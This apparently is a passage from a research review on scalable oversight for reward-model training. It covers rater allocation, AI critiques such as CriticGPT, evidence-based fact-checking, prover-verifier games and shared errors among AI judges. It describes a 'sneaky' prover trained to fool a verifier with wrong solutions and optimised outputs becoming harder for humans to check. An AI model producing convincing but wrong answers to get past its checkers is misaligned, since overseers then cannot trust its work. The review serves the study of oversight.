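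Neither study tested preference comparisons, and the rule has a weakness for them. The average human answer is the truth by definition in a survey, but it may be wrong when raters compare two proofs. If 95% of raters choose a fluent proof with a false step, their answers hardly vary, so A is small and the rule assigns few labels to a pair that needs closer checking.

### Asking only easy questions

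The opposite strategy, asking only questions that raters can answer reliably, produces clean labels but leaves gaps in what the reward model can learn. Suppose better style is worth 1 and correctness is worth 2. Raters judge style with β = 1 and correctness with β = 0.25, and the two responses in each comparison differ only in style or only in correctness. The developer can afford 1,000 labels.

| Strategy | Labels on style | Labels on correctness | Standard error for style | Standard error for correctness |
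|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions only | 1,000 | 0 | 0.07 | No information |
| Largest determinant | 500 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Square-root rule | 215 | 785 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The easy questions measure style very precisely but provide no information about correctness. Liu and colleagues chose the determinant to get information about every direction in the reward, because a weakly measured direction can lead to wrong rankings. In this example, their criterion divides the labels equally between style and correctness, however hard correctness is to judge, while the square-root rule assigns most of them to correctness.

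Easy questions can still be enough if they cover the same qualities as the hard ones. A reward model trained on short sums might also reward correctness in long proofs, but only if it can detect errors in them, which labels on short sums don't train it to do.

### AI critiques for raters

Developers can also try to make each rater more accurate. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes language models that OpenAI trained to point out flaws in summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in deliberately misleading summaries written by other people. The researchers also found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques.

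*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew which errors to look for. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

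On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported more bugs that didn't exist, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewing the answer with the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. A second rater without a critique did so 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on the improved labels to see whether it wrote better code. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent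 ones, which could make RLHF worse.

Newer critics can work on much harder material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Reviews by three leading models raised more significant issues than those of the top-rated human reviewer, but the models' points were correct less often, by 6 to 10 percentage points, than the human's, which were correct 92.3% of the time. A rater who accepted the models' criticisms because they couldn't check them would be wrong roughly one time in six.

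#### Evidence helps more than verdicts

To test what raters should be shown, Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Separate groups of crowd workers then saw different parts of its output while checking 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

Workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with only the search results and quoted evidence. No other version, including one that showed AI arguments for both verdicts, gave a statistically significant improvement.

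Dividing the sentences by whether the fact-checker was right shows why. Evidence alone raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and left it about the same where the verdict was wrong (61.5% unaided and 64.0% with evidence). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the fact-checker was right, but made workers significantly less accurate where it was wrong.

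In a later round with evidence, individual accuracy on these sentences was 75.1%. Majority votes were 84.5% accurate, up from 71.3% in the first round, when workers had no help. This 13-point gain is much larger than the 4 points in the controlled comparison, and some of it may come from practice, since workers from earlier rounds could take part again.

The benefit of AI help disappeared as workers gained practice. In a third round, unassisted workers were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Showing workers the evidence then made no significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. For these workers, training may have been a better use of effort than AI help.

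#### Critiques and independence

Showing every rater the same critique can also undo the benefit of voting. Suppose each rater, judging independently, is right 60% of the time, and the critic is right 70% of the time. If every rater follows the critic, each becomes more accurate, but a majority vote of 25 raters is right 70% of the time instead of 85%.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a possible case of raters becoming less independent after reading the same AI critique. Four people read the critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is too little to establish an effect, and the shared critique may have improved the ratings. The gains from voting in the later round of Jain and colleagues' study show that raters who see only evidence can keep some of their independence.

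### Training models to write checkable answers

A developer can change what the rater has to read instead of helping the rater. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They trained a language model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became harder to follow. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

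The proposed remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
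3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the game starts another round.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round is less likely to work in the next, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a weak checker can follow. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds, and by the end they were as accurate as they were on solutions from before training.

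The method raised accuracy about half as much as rewarding correctness alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively, so a developer would have to accept twice as many wrong answers in exchange for answers that people can check.

Kim and Lee avoid this trade-off by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. On grade-school math, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9% of the time, while their version of the ordinary game produced correct solutions only 22.3% of the time. That drop is much steeper than in the original study, and they suggest it may be because their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

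The work on rewritten solutions didn't include a test of whether people could check them, so nobody has yet shown that the approach keeps both benefits. Both methods also need training problems with known answers. A developer could train on such problems and hope the clear style carries over to research-level proofs, but these studies covered only grade-school math.

### Whether AI judges fail on the same items

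If people do badly on hard comparisons, a developer might replace them with AI judges. This solves the problem only if the AI judges are accurate on those comparisons.

Jain and colleagues provide a direct comparison with gold labels. Their fact-checker produced its own verdicts. The first column below can be derived from the other two.

| | 1,638 sentences where the AI was confident | 280 where it was not | All |
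|---|---|---|---|
| AI fact-checker | 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority of unassisted workers | 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |

The AI was more accurate overall, but people were more accurate on the sentences where it was unsure. People also found these sentences harder than the rest, so the items that are hard for people and for the AI partly overlap. The AI's accuracy fell more than people's did on these sentences, partly because of how the researchers chose them.

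*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found a similar overlap in grading riddle answers. Two people disagreed about whether an answer was right in 27% of cases where two AI judges disagreed, but in only about 3% of cases where the judges agreed. The judges also shared about two thirds of their errors. They wrongly rejected about 5% of ordinary correct answers and 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one.

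*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation (0.145) between how hard rating tasks were for people and how hard they were for AI judges. The study compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings by 17 small open models. It counted a task as hard if the ratings were far from what the summary's overall quality, the raters' strictness and the quality being assessed would predict. Checking whether a summary matched its source was more often hard for the AI judges, while judging coherence was more often hard for people.

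Both results may be right. Cong and colleagues measured how unpredictable ratings were, not whether they were wrong, and with only eight human ratings per task, chance would weaken any correlation. Their largest judge had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models. People and AI systems may also share more difficulties on questions of fact than on questions of style.

The evidence that AI judges share errors with each other is stronger:

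- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a specialized judging model made on HealthBench. Three general language models repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, where independent errors would have given 27.5%. A vote among the three never beat the best single judge.
- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five judging methods on records of AI agents using phones. With GPT-5-mini behind them, at least four of the five methods were wrong on the same 48 records, mostly because they rejected successes. With a Qwen model, they were wrong on the same 78, and in 71 of these they accepted a failure.
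- *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an expensive judge that praised a bug in a program. When asked to write the program itself, it succeeded only once in three attempts and made similar mistakes. A cheaper judge succeeded all three times and wasn't fooled. The study covers only a few tasks, but it suggests a cheap check: have the judge solve the task before trusting its verdict.

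A panel of AI judges has the same weakness as a panel of people who share a bias, and the bias depends on the underlying model. Mixing people and AI judges works better when their errors differ. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method that predicts how good a reward model would be under different ways of splitting the comparisons between people and AI, then picks the best split. The paper's experiments didn't include reinforcement learning.

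Jain and colleagues used a simpler rule, sending workers only the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the workers also saw the evidence. About 167 sentences still had the wrong label, and no person had checked roughly 124 of these because the AI was confident about them. More effort on the 280 uncertain sentences could not correct those errors, and the developer would need gold labels on a random sample of the confident verdicts just to learn that the errors existed.
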